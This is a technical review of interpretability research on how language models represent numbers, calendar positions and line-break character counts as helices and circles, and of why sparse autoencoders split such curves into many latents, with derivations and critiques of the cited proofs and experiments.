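Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for a geometric algorithm in how language models do ordinary addition. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two integers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

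In GPT-J's activations for the numbers 0 to 360, a Fourier transform showed strong repeating patterns with periods 2, 5 and 10. The largest principal component for 0 to 99 also rose roughly in a straight line. They combined the two observations in a formula for the activation at the token for the number a,

h(a) = C·B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …] for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

where C is a fitted matrix. One period and the straight part would give an ordinary helix, a spiral like the thread of a screw. With four periods, the number has a position on several circles at once, like a time on a clock with several hands, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call the result a generalized helix. B has nine entries, although sin(2πa/2) is zero for every whole number. They added the period 100 partly because it was strong in the data and partly because people write numbers in base 10.

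To test the formula, they replaced the activation at *a* with the value the formula gives for a different number, and measured how much the score of the corresponding answer rose. For each of six tasks, the table shows the largest effect in any layer as a percentage of the effect of patching in the real activation. It compares the formula with principal components, circles without the straight part, and a polynomial in *a*. The percentages for *a* mod 2 mean less than the others, because even the real activation has little effect on that task.

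| Task | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| a mod 2 | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

For addition and subtraction, the helix works nearly as well as the real activation and clearly better than the principal components, which can follow whatever varies most. The straight part of the helix contributes little. The helix does worse than the principal components on division, multiplication and the equation, so the activations must contain useful information about numbers that the formula leaves out.

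The controls are stronger than those for the weekdays. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit anything. Removing the helix from the activation hurt addition about as much as removing the whole activation, so the helix is necessary for the effect and sufficient for most of it.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotation, an algorithm known as the Clock from earlier work on small transformers. On a circle with period T, the number a has the angle 2πa/T, and adding b means turning by another 2πb/T. In GPT-J, they trace the process through the layers:

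1. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of a and b to the last token. (A head is one of the parallel units that make up an attention module.)
2. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for a + b.
3. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn this helix into scores for the answer.

In some layers, the nine-term formula for a + b reproduced the effect of the last token's activation better than 27 principal components did. Twenty of GPT-J's 448 attention heads accounted for about 84% of the effect of all heads. Kantamneni and Tegmark also modelled the inputs to the most important 1% of neurons as waves in a, b and a + b, and these fits gave about 75% of the performance of the real inputs.

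The second step is the crucial one, and they could not find out how it works. A rotation needs products of coordinates, as in

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

and they were unable to isolate this computation in the model. Finding a helix for a + b doesn't settle the matter either. If a model stores every number as a helix, it will store the sum as one too, no matter how it arrived at the sum. Small transformers trained on modular addition sometimes use a rival algorithm, the Pizza, which also works on circles. So the evidence that the models encode numbers for addition as a helix is strong, and the evidence that they add by rotating it is a good deal weaker.

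### Adding months as numbers

A model might rotate the month circle in the same way. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with questions such as "what month is six months after August?". For durations of up to one full cycle, the model answers 82% of questions about months correctly, 92% about weekdays and 97% about the 24 hours of the day.

They first looked for where the model combines the month with the duration, using distributed alignment search to learn small subspaces at the last token. Swapping the starting month just before the layer 18 MLP changed the answer as predicted in nearly every case. Just after the MLP, the success rate of that swap fell by about 80 percentage points, and swapping the answer month began to work instead. Ordinary addition shows the same pattern in that layer.

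If the model were rotating the month circle, the circle should be present at the last token in layer 18. Probes detected it at the month's own token in every part of the network, as Engels and colleagues had found, but at the last token they detected it reliably only from layers 22 to 25. This is weak evidence that the circle is absent earlier, because the probes covered only the five largest principal components. Experiments that move activations between tasks are more convincing.

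Feucht and colleagues patched the activation for "6+8=" into a prompt about months. The model tended to answer February, the second month, as expected if it received the sum 14 and then subtracted 12. Such patches produced the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. For months, this rate was about the same as the model's accuracy on normal prompts.

They then did the reverse and patched "six months after August" into an addition prompt, which raised the probability of 14, the sum of six and August's number, eight. Patching from two questions whose answer is March, but whose sums are 3 and 15, produced different numbers. Both questions would have the same position on a twelve-month circle, so the patched subspace must hold the sum before the model wraps it around the year. The model seems to compute this sum even for many questions it gets wrong. Patching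 from months prompts that it answers incorrectly, such as "twenty months after October", produced the right sum in 63% of interventions.

The sum itself is stored on circles with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, close to those of the number helix. Feucht and colleagues trained probes for these circles on addition alone, then used them to steer answers about months, weekdays and hours towards a chosen sum. The steering worked, but they had to enlarge the circles tenfold, which they think suggests that these features alone may not fully override the later computation.

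They also partly explained the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not. Only 28 neurons, 0.2% of the MLP in layer 18, do most of the adding. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the others in that layer to zero reduced it only to 86%. The neurons form groups, one for each period, and each group writes to the circle with that period. In Llama's MLPs, a neuron multiplies two values computed from its input. On the calendar tasks, about 17 of the 28 neurons have one value that depends on the starting month or hour and another that depends on the duration. Their product is the kind of term that the formula for cos(α + β) requires. On plain addition, however, both values depend on both numbers, so the neurons do not match the formula exactly.

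This is consistent with the interventions of Engels and colleagues. Putting a different month at the month token changes the answer under either algorithm, because the model has to identify the month before it can turn August into 8. The month circle is an input to the arithmetic, which runs on other circles. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only questions that count forwards, so it is unknown whether Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B work the same way. They also did not trace how the model turns 14 into February. The month circle may well play a part in that step, since it appears at the last token a few layers later.

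### Comparing two curves

The best example of a model computing with the shape of a curve comes from line breaking. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text of a fixed width. The model receives tokens, not an image of the page, so it must track the number of characters since the last line break, infer the width from earlier lines, and determine whether the next word will fit. Gurnee and colleagues wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and the model predicted the breaks with high probability by the third line.

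The average activations for character counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve rather than a line, and six principal components are needed to capture 95% of its variance. A linear probe after layer 1 still predicts the count almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.985, but this shows only that one direction through the curve rises steadily with the count.

Gurnee and colleagues first noticed the curve through a dictionary of 10 million sparse features that they trained with an SAE variant. Ten of its latents respond to position in the line. For example, one is active between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65. The ranges widen as the character count grows. Two or three latents are active at a time, and together they reproduce the curve well, apart from slight kinks near each latent's direction.

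Two interventions link the curve to the model's behaviour. Removing the subspace from an early layer made the model's predictions much worse where the next token was a line break and had little effect elsewhere. Gurnee and colleagues also took a prompt whose last line had 42 characters and replaced the average activation for 42 with the average for other counts. They made this change within six dimensions, at the last two tokens and in three early layers, and it was enough to change whether the model broke the line. They warn that removing a subspace can also damage unrelated features that share it, but they think this is less likely here because the count is active on most tokens.

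This is the same kind of evidence as for the weekdays, but the study also follows the curve through the weights of individual attention heads. A head multiplies the vector of the current token by one matrix to get a query, and the vectors of earlier tokens by another to get keys. It attends most to the token whose key has the largest dot product with the query. The current token's vector encodes the character count i, and the vector of the last line break encodes the line width k.

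Suppose each were stored along a single line. The dot product would then be proportional to i·k, which grows with both numbers and has no peak where they are nearly equal. Now suppose they lie on a circle, at angles θ(i) and θ(k), and that the matrices turn one of them by a fixed angle φ. The dot product is then proportional to

cos(θ(i) − θ(k) + φ)

which is largest when i is a fixed distance below k. The head can thus detect the end of a line of any width with one rotation.

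The real curve has more than two dimensions, but the weights are consistent with this calculation. Before the matrices act, the cosine similarity between the count and width directions is at most about 0.25, and it is highest when the two values are equal. Afterwards, the maximum is almost 1, and similarity is highest when the width is slightly larger than the count. A randomly chosen head in the same layer shows almost no such structure.

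One head isn't enough, because its output is about the same with 5 characters left as with 17. The model uses several heads with different offsets, and their sum traces a curve in two dimensions that separates all the distances. Near the end of the network, the number of characters left and the length of the next word lie in almost perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. Such a boundary, fitted to averages and applied to real text, ranked a randomly chosen line break above a randomly chosen non-break 91% of the time.

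The extra dimensions also make neighbouring values easier to tell apart. If 150 counts lay along one ray, spaced widely enough to distinguish neighbours, the largest count would need a vector with a very large norm, and the transformer's normalization steps would shrink the gaps again. On a curve, all the vectors can have similar norms. Modell and colleagues add that bending a curve into more dimensions lets later layers read more functions of the value with a single linear map. In their construction, the curve needs p + 2 dimensions for a linear map to read all polynomials up to order p.

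Gurnee and colleagues derive the curve's ripples from the same trade-off. Ideally, the vector for each count would be similar to those of neighbouring counts and perpendicular to all the others, but that would take about as many dimensions as there are counts. Keeping only the few leading eigenvectors of this ideal similarity matrix produces a rippled curve. Karkada and colleagues use much the same mathematics, taking the leading eigenvectors of a matrix whose entries depend only on distance. Their matrix comes from word co-occurrence, which can't directly explain the geometry of character counts because a character count is not a word. The need to tell counts apart is a more plausible source.

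The evidence comes from one model whose weights are not public, and from a task that models learn unusually well. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) instead trained a model to adopt the shape. The model was off by 4.6 characters on average after fine-tuning on line-breaking itself, 7.3 after fine-tuning that pushed its counts onto an idealized helix, and 7.9 after training that made the count readable as a number. Imposing the helix therefore helped less than training on the task, perhaps because a curve is of little use without attention heads that can rotate it.

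## Why a sparsity penalty splits a circle into many latents

The character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku lies almost entirely in six dimensions, yet the dictionary that Gurnee and colleagues trained uses ten latents for it. This is a mild case of fragmentation, in which a dictionary spreads one variable over more latents than the variable's embedding dimension requires. The extra latents result from the sparsity penalty and aren't needed for good reconstruction. For a circle, we can calculate the size of this effect.

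### The cost of a point on the circle

Take activations that lie evenly around a circle of radius 1, and an SAE with n decoder directions at equal angles in the same plane. Latent activations can't be negative, so the cheapest way to build a point exactly is to combine the two directions on either side of it. The angle between neighbouring directions is 2π/n. If the point lies at an angle φ from one of them, the two latents have the activations

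a = sin(2π/n − φ) / sin(2π/n)

b = sin φ / sin(2π/n)

which add up to

a + b = cos(φ − π/n) / cos(π/n)

This sum is the point's L1 cost. It equals 1 when the point lies exactly on a decoder direction and is largest halfway between two. The average over the whole circle is

tan(π/n) / (π/n)

The table's second column assumes exact reconstruction. The third gives the total loss, ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·L1, for the activations that minimise it. The L1 penalty shrinks these activations somewhat.

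| Latents (n) | Mean L1 cost | Mean loss at λ = 0.1 | Largest error with one active latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.654 | 0.1556 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 1.273 | 0.1224 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 1.055 | 0.1026 | 0.38 |
| 24 | 1.006 | 0.0980 | 0.13 |
| 32 | 1.003 | 0.0978 | 0.10 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.0975 | 0 |

Three latents can reconstruct the circle perfectly, and four can do it with a very simple encoder, using one latent for each end of two perpendicular axes. Adding more latents still lowers the L1 penalty, and going from 4 to 24 cuts its mean by 21%. The penalty can't fall below 1, because unit vectors can't add up to another unit vector unless their coefficients sum to at least 1. With n latents, the mean penalty exceeds this minimum by about 3.3/n², so doubling the number of latents removes roughly three quarters of the excess.

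Adding latents lowers the sparsity penalty because decoder directions that lie closer to the data allow smaller activations. The number of active latents doesn't contribute, since almost every point uses two whether the dictionary has 4 directions or 24. As the dictionary grows from 4 directions to 24, the arc on which each latent is active shrinks from 180 degrees to 30.

A real encoder can't always produce the ideal activations behind the table. With more than four latents, the ideal activation has a sharp peak at the latent's own direction, while ReLU(w·x + b) gives a rounded one, so it was unclear whether training would produce such solutions. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from the unit circle, using 4, 8 and 24 latents. The larger SAEs covered the circle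 with latents that were active more rarely, a pattern they call tiling. Adding latents lowered the loss only slightly, as the calculation predicts, but the loss kept falling for dozens of latents before levelling off. Michaud and colleagues add that such solutions are not obviously better for interpretability.

If only seven points on the circle ever occur, one for each day of the week, a latent for each point reduces the L1 penalty to exactly 1, and an eighth latent can't lower it further. More latents help only if the points for one day spread out along the circle, for example because the model also represents the time of day.

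A penalty on the *number* of active latents, as in JumpReLU, favours splitting for another reason. Exact reconstruction takes two active latents at almost every point, however large the dictionary. Using only one reduces the penalty by λ but adds a squared error that averages about 3.3/n² with n directions. At λ = 0.1, six directions are enough for one latent to give a lower average loss than two. But the error with a single latent can be as large as sin(π/n), so keeping it below 0.1 everywhere takes 32 directions. A unit spanning the whole plane would need two coordinates and have no error.

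### How many directions a sphere needs

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, extend this count to more dimensions. They consider a feature that can take any position on a sphere of radius t inside a subspace of dimension d_f. (They call d_f the intrinsic dimension, but it is the embedding dimension, 2 for a circle.) A dictionary of N directions must come within a distance ε of every point on the sphere, using at most k directions for each point. If k is smaller than d_f, then

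N ≥ C·(t/ε)^((d_f − k)/k)

where C depends on d_f and k but not on ε. If k is at least d_f, then d_f perpendicular directions are enough and the error is zero.

The proof compares areas. Any k directions span a k-dimensional subspace, and the points of the sphere within ε of that subspace form a thin band. The area of each band is at most a constant times (ε/t)^(d_f − k). N directions give at most k·N^k such bands, which together must cover the sphere.

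For a circle with one active latent, the exponent is 1, which matches the calculation above. With t = 1 and ε = 0.1, the exact number is 32 directions, or 16 if activations may be negative, since each direction then also covers its opposite. The number grows quickly with the dimension of the feature and falls quickly as more latents are allowed to be active. If d_f = 6 and t/ε = 10, the factor multiplying C is 100,000 for k = 1, 100 for k = 2 and 10 for k = 3.

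The exponential growth applies only to features that fill a patch of the sphere. A helix in three dimensions is still a curve, so it doesn't fill a patch. The number of directions needed to cover a curve grows only in proportion to 1/ε, however many dimensions the curve bends through. The bound therefore overstates how many directions a character count or a date needs.

Dalili and Mahdavi also extend the bound to activations that contain several features at once. Interference between the features adds to ε, which weakens the bound, and the proof requires the features' subspaces to be nearly perpendicular. With 20 features active, no two directions from different subspaces may have a cosine similarity above about 0.026.

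Even where it applies, the bound gives only the requirement for a given k. An L1 penalty doesn't limit k, so an SAE could avoid the problem by using d_f latents for every point.

### Why the true basis is not a minimum

Dalili and Mahdavi therefore ask whether the L1 objective would keep the compact solution if an SAE had it. Suppose the dictionary contains d_f perpendicular directions v₁, v₂, … that span the feature's subspace exactly. For an activation h, the loss is

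½‖h − Σ aⱼdⱼ‖² + λ·Σ|aⱼ|

Activations may be negative here, and each input gets the activations that minimise its loss. Because the directions are perpendicular, L1 shrinks each coordinate separately by λ. If every coordinate is larger than λ, the part of h that remains unexplained is

r = λ(±v₁ ± v₂ ± …)

which has the length λ√d_f. A single direction pointing straight at the input would have left only λ. On a circle, the difference is 1.41λ against λ.

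Now add another unit direction w in the same subspace, with coordinates c₁, c₂, … along the axes. Under an L1 penalty, a direction stays unused as long as its dot product with the residual r is at most λ in size. For inputs whose coordinates have the same signs as those of w,

w·r = λ(|c₁| + |c₂| + …) = λ‖c‖₁

This is greater than λ unless w is one of the axes. Giving w a small activation a, with the others unchanged, changes the loss by

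−aλ(‖c‖₁ − 1) + a²/2

The best choice is a = λ(‖c‖₁ − 1), and it saves ½λ²(‖c‖₁ − 1)².

Proposition 7 of the paper states that the *average* loss drops by at least this amount, but the proof establishes this saving only for inputs in the region where the signs match. Elsewhere, it shows only that the loss doesn't rise, so the average drop is positive but may be smaller than the stated bound. The bound is false for strong penalties. On a circle with λ = 0.75t and the diagonal as the new direction, it gives an average drop of at least 0.048t², but the loss can't drop by more than 0.031t² on any input.

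Theorem 8, the main result, does average over inputs. It starts from the perfect basis plus one spare direction that is inactive where all coordinates are positive, and rotates the spare direction towards the diagonal. The average loss stays flat at first and then falls by at least

2^−(d_f + 1)·λ²(f − 1)²

where f is the dot product of the rotating direction with the residual, divided by λ. It ends at √d_f. The power of two reflects the share of the sphere on which all coordinates are positive. The basis is therefore not a minimum of the loss.

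The actual drop can be much larger than the guaranteed one. On a circle with t = 1 and λ = 0.1, the guaranteed drop is 0.0002. Calculated directly with the best activations, the drop is from 0.118 to 0.109, about forty times as much, because the new direction also allows much smaller activations on the two axes.

Dalili and Mahdavi prove that a better dictionary exists and that no barrier separates it from the basis, but they don't prove that training reaches it. Where the loss is flat, the spare latent is inactive and gets no gradient from the inputs in question, so gradient descent on those inputs doesn't move it. The theorem therefore doesn't fully support their statements that the basis is unstable and that the objective drives a trained dictionary away from it.

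They go on to argue that adding directions keeps paying until every input lies within an angle of order λ/t of some direction. This would take a number of latents of order

(t/λ)^(d_f − 1)

which is the covering bound for k = 1 and ε = λ. They make this argument in the running text and don't state it as a theorem, and the circle shows that one can't take it literally. Between two active neighbours at an angle δ, the residual has the length λ/cos(δ/2). This is more than λ for any gap, so another direction halfway between them always lowers the loss a little. There is no final number of latents. Nor does k reach 1, since at λ = 0.1t about nine points in ten still use two latents. The count is more useful as a resolution. Once a dictionary is this fine, using only the nearest latent causes an error no larger than λ, which is about what shrinkage costs anyway.

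Several of the assumptions are harmless. An SAE can't use negative activations, but the argument still works if it has a latent for each end of each axis, 2d_f in all. It also can't compute ideal activations for each input, but a ReLU latent that is weakly active only near the diagonal is enough to lower the loss. The uniform distribution over the sphere matters more for the final number of latents than for the first step, as the seven weekdays show. Assuming that only one feature is present at a time does limit the argument, because interference from other features could be larger than the small reduction in loss. The argument also depends entirely on the L1 penalty.

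### What carries over to TopK

TopK SAEs have no such penalty, so the argument from the residual does not apply to them. (Some variants restore a penalty, such as the two in *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026), which act on the activations before the selection.) The covering bound also disappears once k ≥ d_f, which holds for most features at the usual values of k. If the SAE had only a circle to reconstruct, four latents would do it perfectly and a fifth would not improve the reconstruction.

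Even so, TopK SAEs fragment curves. Dalili and Mahdavi fitted dictionaries with 256 latents to a circle, a sphere and a helix, and report that all five standard SAE types, including TopK and BatchTopK, spread each shape over tens to hundreds of latents. Their plot colours each point by the most closely aligned latent, so it shows how many latent directions lie near the shape but not how many latents are active together. Bhalla and colleagues also found fragmentation in language models, using five types of SAE, only one of which used L1. Dalili and Mahdavi present their theorem as the explanation for that finding, but it can apply only to the L1 case.

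Competition between features may explain the splitting in TopK autoencoders. All the features on a token share the same k active latents, so using one for a feature leaves fewer for the others. Suppose four circles are present and k = 4. Exact reconstruction would take eight active latents, two per circle. With only one active latent per circle, the error on each circle can be as large as 0.71 if the dictionary has four directions for it, but only 0.10 if it has 32. Training on reconstruction error alone therefore favors tiling in this case. More generally, a shared limit acts like a penalty on the number of active latents, with λ equal to the error that the last available latent would remove if used on another feature.

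The mathematics is certain only in the extreme case where the limit leaves each feature fewer latents than it has dimensions. Nobody knows whether real tokens come close to this case, because nobody knows how many features are present on a token or how large they are.

Bhalla and colleagues give a theorem about when an SAE can avoid fragmentation. An SAE *captures* a shape, in their terms, if a small fixed group of latents reconstructs all of it. The theorem guarantees capture if the reconstruction is good, some group of latents spans exactly the shape's subspace, and no two decoder directions are too similar. For a circle, the limit on cosine similarity is 1/3. Eight evenly spaced directions around a circle have a similarity of 0.71 between neighbours, so the last condition rules out tiling. The theorem also replaces the SAE's own encoder with an idealized one. It shows that capture is possible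 but doesn't explain why training so often fails to produce it.

Their experiment with artificial data is more informative. They built 48 shapes of eight kinds in a space of 128 dimensions, made each sample the sum of four shapes, and trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents and values of k from 3 to 25. Judging by their embedding dimensions, four shapes need ten or eleven active latents on average. Capture was best near k = 4 and got worse on both sides. Competition alone doesn't explain this, because fragmentation would then decline as k approached ten or eleven and stay low above that. At high k, many overlapping latents were active for each point, a pattern that Bhalla and colleagues call dilution. A second measure, based on which latents are active together, gave the clearest groups at k of about 8 to 16, so the best value depends on the measure. By both measures, though, setting k too high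 causes problems, probably because TopK doesn't penalize extra active latents and so doesn't discourage redundancy.

*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* reports a result that is harder for the competition hypothesis to explain. The featurizer's units are blocks of three directions, so one block can hold any of the shapes, and TopK selects whole blocks. With four shapes in each sample and k = 4, every shape could have its own block. Some shapes still split in two. Which shapes split varied between training runs, and each shape occupied a single block in at least one of ten runs. Reducing the number of blocks from 256 to 128, exactly one per shape, didn't help. With k = 8, every shape split.

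Splitting gets worse when the limit is looser, so scarcity can't explain it. The paper follows 83 pairs of blocks through training and suggests another cause. Early on, both blocks in a pair begin to specialise in the strongest directions of the same shape. Each then learns only from the samples on which it is active, which reinforces their differences until they hold nearly perpendicular parts of the shape. Removing either block would then raise the loss, because each covers something the other lacks. The paper notes that this is not fully understood, since the two blocks would reconstruct best together but are not often active together. If this account is right, some fragmentation is an accident of training and would occur even if the objective did not reward it.

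### Common variables against rare ones

A circle that takes up 24 latents matters little in a dictionary of a million. Michaud and colleagues worry about a case in which common variables absorb most of the dictionary. Their model assumes that each latent serves a single feature and that features lie in perpendicular subspaces. The average loss then splits into a sum over features,

p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + p₃L₃(n₃) + …

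where pᵢ is the share of tokens on which feature i is present, nᵢ is the number of latents it receives, and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss that remains on it. The nᵢ have to add up to N, the size of the dictionary. Features are in order of frequency, and frequency falls as a power of rank:

pᵢ ∝ i^−(1+α)

If every feature is a single direction that is either on or off, each feature needs only one latent. A dictionary of N latents then learns the N most common features.

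Now suppose instead that every feature is a curve or surface whose loss falls gradually, as L(n) = n^−β. In the best allocation, one more latent must bring the same gain everywhere, so pᵢ·nᵢ^−(1+β) is the same for all features. This gives

nᵢ ∝ i^−γ, with γ = (1+α)/(1+β)

If β is larger than α, the number of features found still grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller than α, then γ is greater than 1, and the sum of i^−γ over all features is finite. The most common features then keep a fixed share of the dictionary no matter how large it gets. The rarest feature found is the one that receives about one latent, which means that the number of features found grows only as

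N^((1+β)/(1+α))

If α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 1.1/1.5, or about 0.73, so a dictionary ten times as large covers only 5.4 times as many features. About 30% of all latents represent the most common feature, and about 65% represent the ten most common.

A single such feature can take up most of a dictionary. In a simulation with α = 0.5, Michaud and colleagues gave only the most common feature a loss that falls as n^−β when n latents are assigned to it. For every other feature, one latent removed the loss completely. When β was much smaller than α, a dictionary of 100 million latents represented only 3 million features. For β = 0.1, a latent for the rarest feature represented, with rank D, must reduce the loss as much as one more latent for the most common feature, so D^−1.5 = 0.1·n^−1.1. With n close to 100 million, D is about 3.3 million, so about 97% of the latents would describe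 the most common feature.

The result depends on whether real curves have such a small β, and a circle doesn't. Under L1, the part of its loss that more latents can remove falls as 1/n², so β = 2. For a sphere in d_f dimensions, the same geometry gives an exponent of 2/(d_f − 1), which is below 0.5 only from six dimensions upwards. In experiments with trained SAEs, Michaud and colleagues found that high-dimensional spheres could take up at least 10,000 latents without the loss levelling off. For spheres of dimension 6 to 8, they measured a β of roughly 0.05. This is lower than the geometric exponent, at least partly because the total loss includes a part that no dictionary can remove. So circles such as the weekdays are unlikely to take up most of a dictionary's latents, but a common feature that fills a sphere in many dimensions might.

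Their estimates of α are less reliable. In two SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma models, they ranked the latents by how often they are active and found that frequency falls with slopes of −0.57 and −0.74. They read this as an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But in their own formula the slope is −(1+α), which would make α negative, and their model doesn't allow that. They also warn that latents needn't correspond to features one to one. Their second estimate, which they call highly speculative, uses the rate at which language models improve with size and gives an α of 0.07 to 0.34.

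### When the radius varies

All the calculations so far keep the radius fixed, but features in real models vary in intensity, and the weekday points in GPT-2 form something closer to a cone than a ring. Michaud and colleagues therefore repeated their experiments with points at distances between 0.5 and 2 from the centre. The tiling stopped, and the loss levelled off at about 2d_f latents, probably one for each end of each axis. JumpReLU SAEs behaved the same way.

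The encoder is the more likely explanation for this. The L1 cost of decoder directions can't account for it, because doubling the radius doubles the ideal activations, so tiling should save the same percentage at every distance. A latent that is active only on a narrow arc needs a threshold on its projection v·x, and the projection grows with the radius. A threshold of 0.71 limits the latent to within 45 degrees of its direction at radius 1, but at radius 0.5 the latent is never active, and at radius 2 it is active up to 69 degrees away. Only a threshold of zero gives the same arc at every radius, and that arc is half the circle. With arcs this wide, the mean L1 cost stays at 1.273 times the radius, the value for four latents, even if there are many more latents.

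This is the strongest reason to doubt that tiling uses up large dictionaries. It also shows the limits of the L1 basis theorem, which assumes ideal activations. Averaging the theorem over several radii still gives a lower loss for a finer dictionary, but SAEs trained under those conditions hardly split the feature.

The exception may not extend to TopK, which Michaud and colleagues didn't test in these experiments. TopK keeps the latents with the largest projections, and doubling an activation doesn't change which ones those are. A TopK latent can therefore fire on only a narrow arc at every radius.

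Real features may also be less simple than a ring with varying radius. If a curve ripples through many extra dimensions, as the character counts do, the SAE may find other solutions, and Michaud and colleagues are unsure what would happen. They looked for direct signs of tiling in Gemma Scope and found few decoder directions nearly parallel to another. An SAE they trained on an image model had many, though some may be duplicates. They conclude that the question remains open because it depends on how often the true features occur and what shapes they have, and neither is known.

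## How trained dictionaries divide continuous variables

Michaud and colleagues looked for tiling in the decoder directions of whole dictionaries, without knowing which latents belong to which variable. Bhalla and colleagues instead chose variables whose values they knew, such as the year or the temperature, and examined which latents respond to each value. They distinguish three ways a dictionary can represent a curve or surface.

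### Capture, shattering and dilution

Let M be a shape with embedding dimension k_M, and let zᵢ(x) be the activation of latent i at the point x. An SAE captures M with precision ε if it has a fixed group S of at most k_M latents such that

‖x − Σ_{i∈S} zᵢ(x)·dᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every x on M

The latents in S then act as coordinates for the shape.

If the dictionary uses more latents than this, they can tile the shape. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two forms of tiling. In shattering, the sets of latents active at different points hardly overlap, as when a dictionary has one latent for each weekday. In dilution, several latents are active at each point, the sets overlap from one point to the next, and no group of k_M latents accounts for the whole shape. The total number of latents is then often about ten times the embedding dimension.

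The three cases differ in which latents are active together. Latents that capture a shape activate together, latents that shatter it activate on different inputs, and dilution produces a mixture of both patterns.

The literal definition of capture is too strict for shapes centred on zero, because latents can't be negative. Two perpendicular latents explain half the variance of a centred circle. A fair standard would allow at least k_M + 1 latents, or 2k_M if each axis gets one latent for each end. The problem disappears when the shape lies away from zero. For example, the weekdays in GPT-2 form a cone, and three latents arranged around its axis could all be active for every day.

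### A guarantee for an idealized encoder

The capture theorem of Bhalla and colleagues puts a number on how similar decoder directions may be. Let k be the embedding dimension of M, S a group of k latents that spans its subspace, and μ the largest cosine similarity, ignoring the sign, between any two decoder directions. If the reconstruction error is at most λ everywhere on M and

μ < 1/(2k − 1)

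then S captures M with a precision proportional to λ. The limit on μ falls from 1/3 for a circle to 1/5 for a helix and 1/11 for a curve in six dimensions, such as the character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The proof compares two descriptions of the same point: the exact coefficients c, which use only the latents in S, and the code z, which may use any latents. Both reconstruct nearly the same vector, so the difference z − c decodes to something no longer than λ. An older result on sparse codes then limits the total activation outside S to

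C·λ / (1 − (2k − 1)μ)

where C depends on k and μ. One can therefore drop all the latents outside S at little cost.

This last step doesn't hold for every possible code. A dictionary with more latents than dimensions contains combinations of directions that add up to zero, and a code could include one of them without changing the reconstruction. Bhalla and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing the SAE's encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, which repeatedly adds the one latent whose direction best matches the unexplained part of x, then recalculates all the coefficients. A trained encoder multiplies x by one matrix and applies one selection rule, so it doesn't account for what the other latents have already explained. Matching pursuit can also use negative coefficients, which an SAE can't.

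Superposition weakens the guarantee further, because the theorem covers only one shape. For a sum of shapes, the same argument requires k to be their total embedding dimension. The smaller Llama dictionaries described below have 32,768 directions in 4,096 dimensions, so by the Welch bound μ is at least 0.0146. The condition then fails once the shapes present on a token need 35 dimensions in total. The TopK SAEs in that study use at least 64 active latents per token, so they could easily be in this range. The theorem would then not guarantee capture, though capture may still happen because the condition is sufficient and not necessary.

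### Testing on known shapes

Bhalla and colleagues used 48 shapes in their synthetic benchmark, with six versions each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, disks and line segments. They centred every shape and scaled it to the same average size so that large shapes couldn't dominate training. They added a tiny amount of noise to each sum of four shapes.

They measured capture with a restricted R²:

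1. Take the samples that contain a given shape, along with the shape's true contribution to each.
2. Choose n decoder directions one at a time, each time taking the one that explains most of the remaining variance in this contribution.
3. Set the activations of all other latents to zero and decode.
4. Calculate the share of the contribution's variance that the result explains.

A value near 1 when n equals the embedding dimension indicates capture. This is the score that peaked near k = 4.

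The evidence for a decline below the peak is thin because Bhalla and colleagues tried only one value of k below 4, k = 3, where four shapes have to share three active latents. They describe the dictionary in this range as shattered, but they also note that its latents respond to several unrelated shapes, which is a different problem from dividing one shape into separate regions.

The peak at k = 4 is also hard to reconcile with latents being active together. At that setting each shape has one active latent on average, but a sphere needs at least three at once. Restricted R² is high when a few latents account for most of the reconstruction, whether or not they are active at the same time. This probably explains why the measure based on joint activity pointed to a higher k, around the ten or eleven dimensions that four shapes typically occupy.

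### Measurements on Llama 3.1 8B

For the language model, Bhalla and colleagues collected activations from layer 19 at the last token of texts that vary in one known respect. The variables included these:

| Variable | Text | Number of texts | Shape they expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday | A time of day and a weekday | 420 | Circle |
| Year | "The date is" and a year | 199 | Helix |
| Temperature | A temperature in degrees Fahrenheit | 150 | Line |
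| Age | A person's age in years | 99 | Line |
| Colour | A colour's hex code | About 900 | Paraboloid (a bowl) |
| Formality | Sentences from an existing collection | 1,000 | Line |
| Sentence length | Text from Wikipedia | 5,000 | Line |

They trained 25 L1, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs on 500 million tokens, with 8 or 16 latents per dimension. The L1 SAEs' sparsity was set by their penalty, while the others had targets of 64, 128 or 256 active latents. The main analysis included only the 16 SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance.

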